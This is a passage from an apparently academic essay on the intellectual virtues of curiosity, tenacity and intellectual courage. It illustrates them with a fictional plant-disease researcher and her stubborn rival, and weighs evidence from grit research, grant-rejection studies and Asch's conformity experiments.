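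Whitcomb bases his claim about satisfaction on a comparison with hunger. Jonathan Kvanvig had argued that a person's curiosity ends when she becomes convinced that she has the truth, whether or not she has. Whitcomb replies that a pill might make a starving man feel fed, but it would not give him the food he wants. In the same way, false conviction doesn't give a curious person what she wanted. Whitcomb also notes that it is odd to say that you know your alarm is set but are curious whether it is. He also considers someone with a ticket in an enormous lottery. She has excellent grounds for believing, correctly, that her ticket will lose, but she would be wrong to treat the matter as closed before the draw. She may put the question aside without closing it. Whitcomb concludes that truth and good grounds, even together, cannot properly close an inquiry unless they amount to knowledge.

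The lottery shows when a person ought to stop asking, which may not be when her desire is satisfied. But the comparison with hunger is a good one, because it helps to separate what ends curiosity from what satisfies it, which Kvanvig treated as the same thing. Hill and colleagues note that the cells that start a blood clot respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injury reliably exposes, rather than detecting the wound itself. Similarly, Marta cannot check directly whether she has reached knowledge, so she has to rely on signs of it, such as a clean result that another laboratory can repeat, and on the conviction these signs give her. Kvanvig is probably right that conviction usually ends curiosity, but Whitcomb is right that conviction is not its goal. Victor's curiosity about the olive trees, for example, ended some time ago without being satisfied.

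A desire like this contains a goal, but it need not last. You might hear a song on the car radio, wonder who wrote it, and soon forget the question. Golman and Loewenstein (2018), in *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, describe the object of curiosity as an information gap, meaning a particular uncertainty that a person is aware of. Once you forget the question, you are no longer aware of the uncertainty, so the gap is gone. Curiosity as a passing state can therefore involve almost no persistence.

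The virtue of curiosity is a more settled disposition. Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, holds that a virtuously curious person is characteristically motivated to acquire worthwhile knowledge, or similar goods, that she lacks or believes she lacks. The requirement that the knowledge be worthwhile excludes one of the two opposed vices, an appetite for gossip and trivia. Loyola Marymount University also denies that curiosity about trivial or salacious subjects is a virtue. The other vice is indifference, when someone could learn something important but doesn't care enough to try.

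Watson stresses that virtuous curiosity is stable over time and that it can keep a researcher interested in one topic for years. This is true of some curious people, including Marta. But a curious person may be stable only in her readiness to take up new questions. A naturalist who spends Monday investigating why a moss grows on one side of a wall, and has moved on by Wednesday to the spiders underneath it, may be more curious than Marta but much less persistent. Curiosity seems to be a disposition to acquire goals of a certain kind. How long a person pursues any one of them depends on her other traits.

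The desire Whitcomb describes cannot exist without a question to give it a goal, just as there is no hunger that isn't for food. Inquisitiveness is more complicated. Watson treats it as a special form of curiosity, which a person has if she is characteristically motivated and able to engage sincerely in good questioning. *Educating for Good Questioning* (2018) describes good questioning as the skill of acting competently to elicit worthwhile information. The good questioner judges what to ask, and also whom to ask, when, where and how. For example, someone at a crime scene may have a good question about fingerprints but ask the wrong person, such as the detective's three-year-old daughter.

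A skill, unlike a virtue, needs no particular motive. A pianist who plays only for money is still a skilled pianist, and a barrister may cross-examine a witness superbly without caring what happened. A barrister who no longer wants to find things out is therefore no longer inquisitive, but she still questions as well as before, at least while something else motivates her. Watson argues that questioning is always a way of eliciting information, even when somebody asks a question only to humiliate a colleague. This gives the practice a goal, but the questioner need not share it.

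Some curiosity doesn't seem to begin with a question. In *Curiosity and Exploration* (1966), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished specific exploration, in which an animal or person looks for information to remove a particular uncertainty, from diversive exploration, in which a bored animal or person looks for stimulation from any source. A bored child who opens one drawer after another isn't trying to find out anything in particular. Later psychologists have drawn a related distinction between an uncomfortable need to know, which grows until people learn the missing fact, and a more relaxed interest that they can easily set aside.

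Whitcomb holds that to be curious about an object or a subject is to have questions about it, so he could reply that the child has a new question at each drawer, namely what is inside. That is plausible once her hand is on the handle, but it explains less well why she got up in the first place. One could say that she wanted something new, and novelty does pass the behavioural test in a way. Wherever she starts, she finds her way to something she hasn't seen before, and if her mother calls her away, she comes back to the drawers she hasn't opened. But novelty is a peculiar goal because a thing stops being new once she has found it, so no drawer could end her search the way catching the right insect could end Marta's.

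Exploring without a question matters to inquiry because it can produce questions. Marta noticed the patches of dying trees before she was looking for anything that jumps across roads. If curiosity were only the pursuit of goals, an inquirer without a question could never be curious enough to find one. So curiosity is only partly a disposition to pursue goals persistently. It also includes exploring in ways that produce goals, and giving up a goal for a better one.

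### Tenacity

Of the three traits, tenacity most resembles persistence in Lee and McShea's sense. In *Intellectual Perseverance* (2017), Heather Battaly defines it as a disposition to overcome obstacles in order to keep performing intellectual actions in pursuit of one's intellectual goals. She does not think it is always a virtue. A propagandist who works for years to make a false history look respectable overcomes many obstacles, but his tenacity is not a virtue.

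Tenacity is a virtue only if it lasts for the right amount of time. Irresolution is the vice of giving up too early, as when a student abandons his geometry after five minutes because it is hard. Intransigence is the vice of giving up too late, or never. Thomas Hobbes, for example, spent much of his old age defending his attempts to construct a square equal in area to a circle, long after mathematicians had shown him his errors. The virtue is probably closer to intransigence than to irresolution, since the people we admire for their tenacity generally persisted for longer than most of us would have thought sensible.

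Irresolution is easy to confuse with indifference, since either can make a student stop studying geometry. A student who stops because geometry is hard may want very much to understand it. In the terms of the behavioural test, he has a goal but little persistence. A student who stops because he doesn't care about geometry has no goal to pursue persistently.

Tenacity requires work that is difficult for the person doing it, as well as time spent on it. A researcher who takes ten years to do a year's work because he takes long breaks isn't tenacious. An afternoon of simple sums can require tenacity from a five-year-old but not from her father. In this respect, tenacity goes beyond persistence as Lee and McShea measure it. They measure whether a bacterium gets back on course after a current has carried it away, regardless of whether it finds this difficult.

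Every intellectual virtue takes effort, but tenacity is better understood as the virtue of sustaining that effort. Some philosophers conclude instead that every other intellectual virtue requires tenacity. They argue that virtues are excellences and nobody is excellent for doing what is easy, so each virtue must involve overcoming some obstacle, which is what they take tenacity to be. If they were right, curiosity, tenacity and intellectual courage would all be dispositions to pursue goals persistently. But this definition of tenacity is too broad. A reader who spends one evening giving a fair hearing to an essay she dislikes has overcome an obstacle and shown open-mindedness, but she has not persisted at anything for long.

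Battaly defines tenacity in terms of a person's intellectual goals without specifying them. This seems right, since Marta could be equally tenacious about the wilt, the grammar of a dead language or the orbits of comets. Tenacity requires a goal, because without one there is nothing to continue, but the goal has to come from somewhere else, such as curiosity or an assignment. Someone could be tenacious by temperament and spend her life on questions other people gave her.

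A tenacious person's aim does have to become her own in one respect. Real inquiries are full of interruptions, and her aim must last through them without anyone else restoring it. Moshontz and Hoyle (2020), in *Resisting, Recognizing, and Returning*, observe that everyday persistence is often episodic, with people pausing and resuming a goal many times. They argue that persistence therefore requires not only willpower but also noticing an opportunity to resume and then returning to the goal. Marta's insects fly only in summer, so she drops the problem every autumn and picks it up again in spring. If the head of her institute had to remind her each April what she was trying to find out, she would be relying on the institute's persistence rather than her own.

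### When should Marta stop?

No formula determines how long to pursue an inquiry, but the main considerations are how important the question is, how likely the inquirer is to answer it, and what else she could do with her time. These can conflict, since a question may be important enough to justify a search that will probably fail. A numerical example shows how they combine and how stubborn an inquirer can reasonably be.

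At the start of her fourth summer, Marta thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a night-flying insect carries the fungus. She has learned little about this from her failures so far, because leaking traps spoiled one summer, a storm spoiled another, and the good summer gave evidence against day-flying leafhoppers. If the insect exists, the new traps have a 50 per cent chance of revealing it in a season. Her chance of success this summer is therefore 20 per cent.

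If the traps catch nothing useful in the first summer, the chance that there is an insect to find falls from 40 per cent to 25. Of 100 researchers in Marta's position, 40 have an insect to find, and 20 of those find it that summer. The other 80 find nothing, but 20 of them still have an insect to find. The chance of finding it the next year is then 12.5 per cent, half of 25. The same calculation gives the rest of the table. The last column is for a more hopeful colleague, who starts from 55 per cent.

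| Blank summers with the new traps | Marta's chance of success next summer | The hopeful colleague's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% |

If finding the carrier would be worth ten times as much as Marta's best alternative use of a summer, she should go on while her chance of success is at least 10 per cent. On that basis, she should run the traps for two summers and stop if neither turns up the carrier. Stopping after the first would be irresolute, and starting a third would be intransigent. The years she has already spent are irrelevant to the calculation because she can't get them back.

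Deciding when to stop is harder than this suggests, because Marta will be tired and discouraged when she has to do it. In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that perseverance is more than willpower, because people often give up after losing confidence that they would succeed by continuing. The setbacks that undermine their confidence, such as rejections and failed trials, are usually real evidence that success is less likely. A person who stays confident through them therefore seems to be ignoring what she has learned.

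Morton and Paul reply that this resilience can be rational, although it often isn't. Evidence seldom justifies only one degree of confidence, and reasonable people may differ over how much of it they need before they change their minds. A person with grit can reasonably demand more evidence that she will fail than a detached observer would. How much more depends partly on her usual surroundings. For instance, if the people around her tend to discourage her for bad reasons, a habit of discounting setbacks will serve her better than it would someone whose advisers are careful and well informed.

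The table gives a rough idea of how much persistence hope can justify. If 40 and 55 per cent are both reasonable readings of the evidence at the start, Marta may adopt the more hopeful one, and she will then run the traps for three summers instead of two. Hope would not justify ten summers, because each blank season lowers the chance on either reading. She cannot reasonably choose a new and more hopeful starting point after every failure so that the chance never falls. Victor does this by deciding, whenever his meters show nothing near a dying tree, that the masts must work in some way his meters can't detect.

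Blaming the equipment protects Marta's theory but also weakens the case for another summer of searching, unless she can build better traps. Suppose she decides that her traps are so poor that they would catch the insect only 30 per cent of the time if it existed. A blank summer then lowers the chance that the insect exists only from 40 per cent to about 32. But the chance of catching it next year with the same traps is now under 10 per cent.

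A person can persevere without being hopeful. Marta might accept the 12.5 per cent, expect to fail, and go on because the answer would be worth so much. She would then not need the resilience that Morton and Paul describe. But many people may find it hard to get up at three in the morning to empty traps they expect to be useless, and a somewhat generous reading of the evidence may keep their work careful.

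Marta has a further reason not to follow the numbers too closely. If she recalculated her chances after every wet night, she would do little else, and she might well give up on the worst night of the season. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that intentions about the future should be stable, meaning appropriately resistant to change. Makowski accepts this in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016) and adds plasticity as a further norm for plans. Marta does something like this if she decides in April to run the traps until October and adjusts where they hang as she learns more. Such resistance to changing plans usually lowers people's scores in laboratory tasks, and psychologists have often treated it as a bias. It can be worth having outside the laboratory, where reconsidering takes effort and rewards may be years away.

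Unlike a torpedo homing in on a ship, a tenacious person has to decide whether her goal is still worth pursuing. Tenacity is therefore persistence controlled by a judgement about when to stop. Deciding in advance when to reconsider, and what result would lead her to stop, keeps her commitment stable without making her intransigent.

### Intellectual courage

The older of the two common accounts of courage, which goes back to Aristotle, is that a courageous person overcomes fear for the sake of something good. Jason Baehr prefers the other, which defines courage by danger rather than fear. In *The Inquiring Mind*, he describes intellectual courage as a disposition to persist with a state or course of action that aims at a good such as knowledge, despite an apparent threat to one's own well-being.

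The accounts disagree about two sorts of people. A war reporter who has grown so used to shelling that she no longer feels afraid is courageous by Baehr's definition but not obviously so by Aristotle's. A student who is irrationally certain that every essay will get him expelled, but hands them in anyway, overcomes plenty of fear. Baehr requires good reason to believe in the threat, so on his account the student would not show courage, though he might show tenacity. Baehr's version fits inquiry better because it ties courage to what the inquirer stands to lose rather than to whether she feels afraid.

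The threat need not be real. Perhaps the head of Marta's institute was bluffing when he told her that she would probably lose her post if she spent another year on insects. She had every reason to believe him, so she showed courage by going on. If the threat had been real but he had never told her about it, her job would have been in danger, but she would have needed no courage to go on.

From the late 1940s, John Stapp, a doctor in the United States Air Force, rode a rocket sled into sudden stops to find out what a pilot's body could survive in a crash or an ejection. One stop subjected him to 46 times the force of gravity. During the experiments he broke ribs, fractured his wrists and suffered a detached retina. He thought it unfair to expose other people to dangers he would not face himself. His case shows why the definition of intellectual courage needs both the desire to know and the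 willingness to face danger. If Stapp had wanted only the thrill, he would have been a daredevil, even with the same injuries. He could have been just as curious and persistent if he had sent a well-built dummy down the track instead, but that would not have taken courage.

Intellectual courage requires a threat to the inquirer as well as a goal. Something can have courage only if things can go badly for it and it can recognise that they might. The behavioural test misses this because it checks only whether a goal is pursued persistently. A torpedo that keeps heading for a ship through gunfire is persistent, but it isn't courageous, because it has no well-being for the guns to threaten and will be destroyed anyway if it succeeds.

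The vices are cowardice and rashness. A cowardly inquirer drops a question or keeps quiet about what she has found when the threat is small compared with what is at issue. A rash one takes risks that the answer doesn't justify. If Stapp had kept riding the sled to confirm a figure that he and everyone else already trusted, he would have become rash without changing his behaviour, because there would have been less left to learn.

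Courage is distinct from tenacity, even in dangerous conditions. Threats usually make work more difficult, so someone who continues in spite of them usually needs both virtues. But some people work better when they are frightened, and they can show courage without having to overcome an obstacle. A junior doctor can also show courage without persisting for long, if she risks her career by telling a professor, in front of his colleagues, that he has misread a scan.

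Baehr's mention of a "state" allows for another kind of case. A historian who has established that her town's founding hero was a slave trader may have no more research to do. Her courage consists in continuing to believe and say this when her neighbours threaten her. She is holding a condition steady, as a thermostat does, rather than moving towards a target, as a torpedo does. But she should hold her belief steady only against threats. If someone finds a document showing that she has confused two men of the same name, she ought to give up the belief at once, and refusing would not be courageous.

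### Loyalty to a question and loyalty to an answer

The historian's double attitude is part of good inquiry in general. A homing torpedo returns to its course after whales divert it, but when its target ship turns, it has to turn too. Likewise, an inquirer has to get back on course after a storm, a rejected grant or a threat, and change course when the evidence changes. Her task is harder than the torpedo's because she has to work out which kind of disturbance she is facing.

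A person can be loyal to a question, staying with it until she knows the answer, whatever it may be, or loyal to an answer, working to see it vindicated. When nothing unexpected happens, the two can look exactly alike. Marta and Victor are both out at dawn with their equipment, and both talk of little else. We can tell them apart as we did with the plankton, by changing one thing at a time. If the patches of dying trees turned out to follow the route of a pruning crew, Marta would put away her traps and start testing saws. If trees began to die in a valley without any masts, Victor would start looking for hidden ones. Marta is persistent and plastic in trying to find out what spreads the wilt, while Victor is persistent and plastic in trying to prove that masts do.

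This describes intransigence in research more precisely. Victor is intransigent because he keeps pursuing one answer after the question has changed, not simply because he goes on for too long. Forty years might be a reasonable time to spend on a disease that is destroying a region's trees.

Loyalty to an answer can still be useful for a while. New ideas usually face some contrary evidence, and a scientist who dropped hers at the first bad result would never learn whether the result or the idea was at fault. Polanyi and Lakatos both accepted that scientists may keep an idea despite such evidence. Tycho Brahe, whose measurements Kepler used, hoped that they would support his own system, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. He had respectable reasons for believing this, but he made no progress towards showing it, because it is false. His attachment to that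 answer still kept him working on the question, and he spent decades measuring the planets' positions as accurately as anyone could before the telescope. Because he did not let his system decide what he wrote down, the measurements were as useful to people who rejected it as to those who accepted it.

An olive grower in the next valley wants the wilt not to have reached his trees, while Marta, when she tests them, wants to know whether it has. Either answer would satisfy her, but the grower wants a no, and he can pursue that without any inquiry, such as by spraying the trees or building a fence. Whitcomb's theory explains this difference well. If the content of curiosity is a question, then curiosity gives a person no reason to prefer one answer to another.

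Marta's curiosity is still a desire for the world to be different in one respect, since she doesn't know the answer and would like to. But suppose she is curious whether a certain sick tree will be alive in spring. If she cut it down tonight, she would know the answer. Taken literally, Whitcomb's theory implies that this would satisfy her curiosity, because it holds that curiosity is satisfied if and only if the person comes to know the answer. Few people would call that finding out. The natural reply is that her real question was whether the tree would survive if she left it alone, and that cutting it down destroys her chance of knowing. This reply seems right, but it adds a requirement to the theory. To want a question settled either way, an inquirer must want to learn which answer is true, and must not be willing to gain that knowledge by making one of them true.

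Experiments often interfere with the world, and this is no objection to them. When Marta infects a healthy tree, she wants to find out whether infection makes it wilt, and she hasn't fixed the result in advance.

Most inquirers want both sorts of thing. Marta would like the trees to live. Watson describes the team from Oxford and AstraZeneca that developed a vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic, whose members wanted people to stop dying. To achieve this, they needed to know which antigen would provoke an immune response and what dose to give. A wrong answer about the dose would have saved nobody, so a wish about the world can give someone a strong reason to want a question settled correctly. The wish becomes dangerous when it includes wanting a particular answer to be the right one. A scientist who wants the pandemic to end has every reason to look hard for signs that her vaccine doesn't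 work, but if she wants her own vaccine to be the one that ends it, she has a reason to look less hard.

None of the three traits is simply a disposition to pursue a goal persistently, though tenacity comes closest. The table describes the traits as they are in a good inquirer, directed at questions, and includes only the agency that each trait's description requires. Philosophers who agree with Zagzebski that every virtue includes a motive for truth would require lasting aims in every row.

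| Trait | Goal | Time span | Degree of agency needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity without a fixed question | Something new | Moments, repeated as often as boredom returns | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Curiosity about a question | To know the answer, whichever it is | Seconds to years; the trait itself lasts while its questions change | Goal-directed behaviour for a passing state, lasting aims for the trait |
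| Tenacity | To answer a question already taken up | Months or years, with interruptions, until the inquiry no longer deserves the effort | Lasting aims, and a judgement about when to stop |
| Intellectual courage | To answer a question, or to hold a well-supported belief | As long as the threat lasts, which may be a minute | Something at stake, and the ability to recognise a threat to it |

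## Do researchers who have these traits inquire better?

Nobody can settle by direct experiment whether tenacity makes scientists better inquirers, because that would mean making a random half of a few hundred young scientists more tenacious and comparing everyone's discoveries thirty years later. Researchers have instead studied proxies for the virtues. Psychologists have asked students how persistent or curious they are and compared the answers with their grades. Economists and sociologists have followed scientists after a funder turned them down or gave them unusual freedom.

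### Grit and curiosity in students

The closest thing to tenacity that psychologists commonly measure is grit, which combines perseverance with commitment to long-term goals. People rate themselves on statements such as "I finish whatever I begin" and "Setbacks don't discourage me". In the best-known result, a paper on cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, reported that those with above-average grit were 99 per cent more likely than average cadets to finish basic training. According to Iowa State University (2016), the psychologist Marcus Credé rechecked the figures and found that the difference was closer to 3 per cent.

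The mistake was to read odds as probabilities. If 95 in every 100 average cadets finish, the odds of finishing are 19 to 1. Doubling those odds to 38 to 1 raises the number who finish to only about 97 in 100.

Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much ado about grit*, combined 584 results from 88 separate samples totalling 66,807 people. Grit was only moderately correlated with performance and with staying on a course. It was so strongly correlated with conscientiousness, an older measure of how diligent and organised people are, that they doubted it was a separate trait. *Does grit protect against the adverse effects of depression on academic achievement?* gives their estimate of the correlation between grit and academic performance as 0.18, and cites other meta-analytic estimates from 0.08 to 0.21. A correlation of 0.18 means differences in grit are associated with about 3 per cent of the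 variation in performance.

The perseverance half of the scale did better than the other half, which measures whether people keep the same interests. Perseverance predicted academic performance even among equally conscientious people. According to *New wine in an old bottle?*, however, the wider evidence that the parts of grit add anything to conscientiousness is mixed at best. It is not surprising that constant interests matter less, since a naturalist who switches from studying moss to studying spiders within a week would score low on consistency but may be an excellent inquirer.

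The main weakness of these studies for this question is that a grit score doesn't separate tenacity from intransigence. Victor would strongly agree that setbacks don't discourage him. Marta, if she sensibly gave up on insects after two summers without results, would have to admit that she doesn't finish whatever she begins. If stopping too late is as bad for inquiry as stopping too early, a straight-line correlation will understate the value of stopping at the right time, because the most stubborn people lower the average results among high scorers. *What Shall We Do About Grit?* (Credé, 2018) lists curved relationships like this among the topics researchers have yet to examine.

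The evidence on curiosity looks stronger at first. In *The hungry mind*, Von Stumm, Hell and Chamorro-Premuzic (2011) combined correlations from earlier research on intelligence, effort, curiosity and academic performance, and fitted statistical models to them. Intelligence was the best single predictor of performance, but curiosity and conscientiousness each predicted it separately and together rivalled intelligence. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Intellectual Curiosity Predicts Academic Success, Study Finds* reports that the analysis drew on 200 earlier studies and that curiosity had about as large an effect as conscientiousness.

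Von Stumm and her co-authors measured curiosity with Typical Intellectual Engagement, a questionnaire about how much people like to think hard and read widely. The trait it measures is close to a settled love of learning, but a student can enjoy difficult books without having a question she badly wants to answer. Later research has also been less encouraging. *Personality, intelligence, and academic achievement* (2023) describes the evidence that such traits benefit achievement as mixed and at times weak.

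Grades are also a poor measure of inquiry. Examiners set questions that somebody has already answered, and they give no marks for noticing that a question is bad. Marta's great contribution was to see that the patches of dying trees needed explaining, and none of her exams would have tested this. Curiosity about something outside the syllabus might well have lowered a student's grade.

We can't tell from correlations alone whether curiosity improves performance or success makes people curious. An experiment could help, since interventions can raise curiosity. Schutte and Malouff (2023) found this by combining 41 randomised trials with a total of 4,496 participants. But they examined curiosity itself as the outcome, so we don't know from their result whether the participants went on to find out more.

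### Rejected by a few points

Setbacks among working scientists resemble Marta's situation more than examinations do. At the United States National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, reviewers score each grant application, and funding depends largely on whether the score reaches a cut-off. Applicants cannot control which side of the cut-off a close score falls on, so rejection near the cut-off is almost a matter of chance.

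*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who had just missed the cut-off for a grant with 561 who had just reached it. All had applied between 1990 and 2005. The two groups did not differ detectably on any of 11 characteristics, including their earlier publications and the standing of their institutions. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

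Over the next ten years, the rejected scientists who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the winners, and their papers had more influence. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the most-cited 5 per cent for their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers. They had received less NIH money in those years and had not made up the shortfall from other funders. Their advantage was modest. Their papers received 32.3 citations on average against 27.0 for the winners' papers, a small gap compared with the variation from one paper to the next.

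Drop-out might explain the apparent improvement. Rejection raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 per cent. If the weakest scientists left, the average among those who stayed would rise even if nobody improved.

By a rough calculation, drop-out could explain only part of the gap. Suppose that the rejected group would have produced hits at the winners' rate of 13.3 per cent, that everyone writes the same number of papers, and that the 12.6 per cent who left would never have written a hit. Their departure would raise the rate among the rest to 13.3 divided by 0.874, or 15.2 per cent, which is still below 16.1 per cent even in this extreme case.

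Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the real scientists. They removed the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, until both groups had lost the same share of their members. This necessarily raised the winners' average, but the rejected scientists still did better.

Some of the other results are less secure. In a further analysis, designed to account for hidden differences between the groups, the advantage was 34 per cent more citations per paper, but chance alone would produce a difference that large almost one time in twenty. When Wang and colleagues counted hit papers per person instead of the share of papers that were hits, the advantage was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Work on popular subjects also gets more citations, and the rejected scientists tended somewhat to move towards such subjects, although this didn't explain the gap.

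The study can't show that tenacity helped the rejected scientists, because chance assigned only the rejections and nobody measured the scientists' character. Changes of topic, collaborators or institution could not account for the improvement, so Wang and colleagues suggest that effort or grit may have played a part. This is a reasonable guess by elimination, but the rejected scientists may instead have learned from the reviewers' comments, or the winners may have been tied for five years to the plans they had promised to carry out. There is some evidence against the last explanation. Scientists with much better scores, who had clearly outperformed the rejected group beforehand, did only about as well as that group afterwards, which suggests that the rejected scientists improved and not merely that the narrow winners got worse.

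The people who left could have been tenacious too. Someone with a mortgage and no grant may take a job at a drug company and keep working on the same question, but she would count as having disappeared in the data.

### Trying again and trying better

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the same NIH records in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* to study people who failed many times. They followed 776,721 grant applications by 139,091 investigators between 1985 and 2015, and looked for the same patterns among start-up founders and terrorist organisations. They compared people who eventually succeeded with those who failed and then did not try again for at least five years.

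Applicants who won a grant after a run of rejections had, on the whole, been rejected about as often as those who gave up, and the two groups started at about the same standard. But the eventual winners tried again faster after each failure, and their second attempts were better than their first. Those who gave up showed no clear improvement in speed or quality. The difference in speed was already visible after the second failure, long before the outcome was known.

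Yin and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An attempt has many parts, such as the budget, the preliminary data and the plan of the experiment, and each part has a quality between 0 and 1. When preparing a new attempt, a person looks back over her last *k* attempts and finds the best version of each part, whose quality is *x*\*. She either reuses that version or writes a new one, whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that she writes a new one is

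*p* = (1 − *x*\*)^α

where α is a positive number. The better the old version, the likelier she is to keep it, and a low α describes somebody who rewrites even good work.

A researcher with an α of 0.4 whose best experimental plan scores 0.8 will rewrite it a little more than half the time, and four times in five the new plan will be worse. This does no lasting harm if she can go back to the old plan. But if she considers only her last two attempts, two bad rewrites in a row will make her lose it. In the model, a person improves steadily only if *k*, the number of recent attempts she considers, is greater than 1/α, which here is 2.5. If she considers two, she will soon stop improving, however often she tries, but with four she will improve at the same rate as someone who remembers every attempt.

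The people who get stuck in this model do more work than the others, because they keep replacing things that were already good. Marta would get stuck the same way if she responded to the storm by throwing out her trap design along with the broken trees. She does better to keep what she learned about catching leafhoppers in the good summer and change only what a night-flying insect requires.

Nobody observed how many earlier attempts each investigator took into account, so the model's *k* is a guess about what produced the patterns. Among the grant applicants, the improvement from first to second attempt was not statistically significant, although it was in the other two datasets. And people who stop improving may give up for that reason, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if they had kept going.

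Even so, the study counts against the idea that successful people are simply those who refuse to quit, and it fits the view of tenacity as persistence controlled by judgement. But the pattern it found can occur without intellectual virtue. The terrorist organisations, for which success meant killing somebody, showed the same pattern as the scientists. Building on past failures helps people reach many kinds of goal, and the data would look the same if every grant applicant had wanted only the money.

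### Freedom to fail

If courage matters because researchers have something to lose, a funder could reduce the need for it by putting less at risk. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested the effect of such funding in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, supported chosen scientists rather than particular projects. Its appointments ran for several years, and it tolerated early failure and let people change direction. The NIH grants used for comparison had shorter review cycles and specified more exactly what the scientist would deliver.

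Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. They estimated that the appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1 per cent. The appointees also produced more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

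The weakness is that the institute did not choose at random. Its judges are good at spotting scientists who are about to do something important, and may have seen promise that didn't yet show in their publications. The appointments also brought money and prestige, which attract citations.

If the result is sound, the funding may have made it safe for timid people to try risky ideas, which would mean that funding can replace courage. Or it may have removed an obstacle for appointees who were already courageous, in which case courage would still be necessary. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is right, because nobody measured how bold the scientists were before they were appointed.

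Scientists mostly believe character matters. Robert Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University, surveyed several hundred distinguished American scientists about the virtues their work needs, and honesty and curiosity ranked highest. The University of Notre Dame lists ten virtues it considers especially relevant to science, including courage, tenacity and wonder, but offers no data on whether scientists who have them do better.

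Surveys like Pennock's are evidence of which traits scientists admire and try to teach, but they are poor evidence of whether those traits improve research, because the respondents are people whose research succeeded. A scientist who spent thirty years stubbornly pursuing a false idea is unlikely to have won the honours needed to be included in the sample, and she might have described perseverance differently.

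### Character or circumstances?

Some philosophers, called situationists, doubt that the traits explain much. They think small features of a person's situation explain her thinking better than her character does. Mark Alfano directed this objection at virtue responsibilism in 2012, and Lauren Olin and John Doris extended it to virtue reliabilism in *Vicious Minds* (2014).

One of the experiments behind the objection concerns intellectual courage. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But each student sat in a group whose other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. The students went along with the group on about 37 per cent of those rounds, and about three-quarters of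 the students did so at least once.

Alfano concluded that most people are at best courageous in a very restricted sense, since they will stand by what they can plainly see unless several people unanimously disagree. Intellectual courage this restricted would be of little use to Marta, whose colleagues unanimously disagreed with her.

When Asch let students write their answers privately after hearing the others, they made far fewer mistakes. Many of them must have known the right answer and been unwilling to say it. Six people who see things differently are some evidence that your eyes are at fault, so it was sensible for the students to give the others' answers some weight, but this doesn't explain most of their wrong answers.

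Olin and Doris argued that if we describe an intellectual power broadly, as good judgement or good eyesight, trivial changes in circumstances affect it so much that it isn't reliable. If we describe it narrowly enough to be reliable, they added, as good judgement when rested, among people who agree and with clearly printed documents, it no longer seems much of an achievement. This argument threatens Sosa's approach in particular, because he ties each virtue to a set of conditions. He can answer that every power has limits. Marta can't recognise a diseased leaf in the dark, but nobody denies that she has the ability to recognise one. This reply works for limits that people can notice and allow for, such as darkness, but less well for influences they don't know about.

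It is unclear how many such influences there are, because some of the experiments have held up better than others. Asch's result has held up. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 similar studies from 17 countries and found that people still conformed, though conformity in the United States had declined since Asch's time. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023, and their participants gave the wrong answer about a third of the time. Paying people for correct answers reduced this to about a quarter.

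Another favourite example, the finding that a good mood makes people more creative, has held up less well. In 1987 Alice Isen and her colleagues gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it wouldn't drip on the floor. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf. Seventy-five per cent of those who had just watched a few minutes of comedy solved the problem, compared with 20 per cent of those who had watched a neutral film, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55. When Matthijs Baas and his colleagues combined the research on mood and creativity in 2008, they found an average correlation of only about 0.15 between a good mood and creative performance, which is no stronger than the correlation between grit and grades.

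Defenders of the virtues often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. About a quarter of Asch's students never gave in, and perhaps they were the brave ones. But Asch didn't test the same people in quite different situations, so his experiment can't show whether their independence was a stable trait. And if hardly anyone has intellectual courage, then people without it do most good research, so good inquiry can't depend on it much.

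A better reply is that people can manage their circumstances. Asch found that the students made far fewer mistakes when one other person in the group gave the right answer. Someone who knows this about herself can find an ally before an important meeting. Marta might ask a colleague at another institute to look at her maps before she defends them at her own. Her independence then depends partly on the situation, but she arranged that situation because she cared about getting the answer right.

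Situationists can also draw on studies of scientists. Wang and colleagues found that a few points on a reviewer's score changed the later work of people who had been alike in every way the study could measure, and the terms of a grant seem to have changed what researchers dared to try. But the evidence that circumstances matter is stronger partly because circumstances are easier to study than character. Researchers can compare nearly identical applicants whom funders accepted and rejected, whereas nobody can assign tenacity to one of two similar people.

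### What would show that a trait is required?

These studies all concern whether the traits help, but a trait could be necessary for inquiry and still make little difference to the averages. Suppose that 80 out of 100 researchers are tenacious, and that 10 of those 80 make an important discovery while none of the other 20 do. Because most of the tenacious researchers also fail, the correlation between tenacity and discovery is only about 0.17, almost the same as the one between grit and academic performance. The same correlation could also arise if tenacity gave everybody a slight advantage and nobody needed it.

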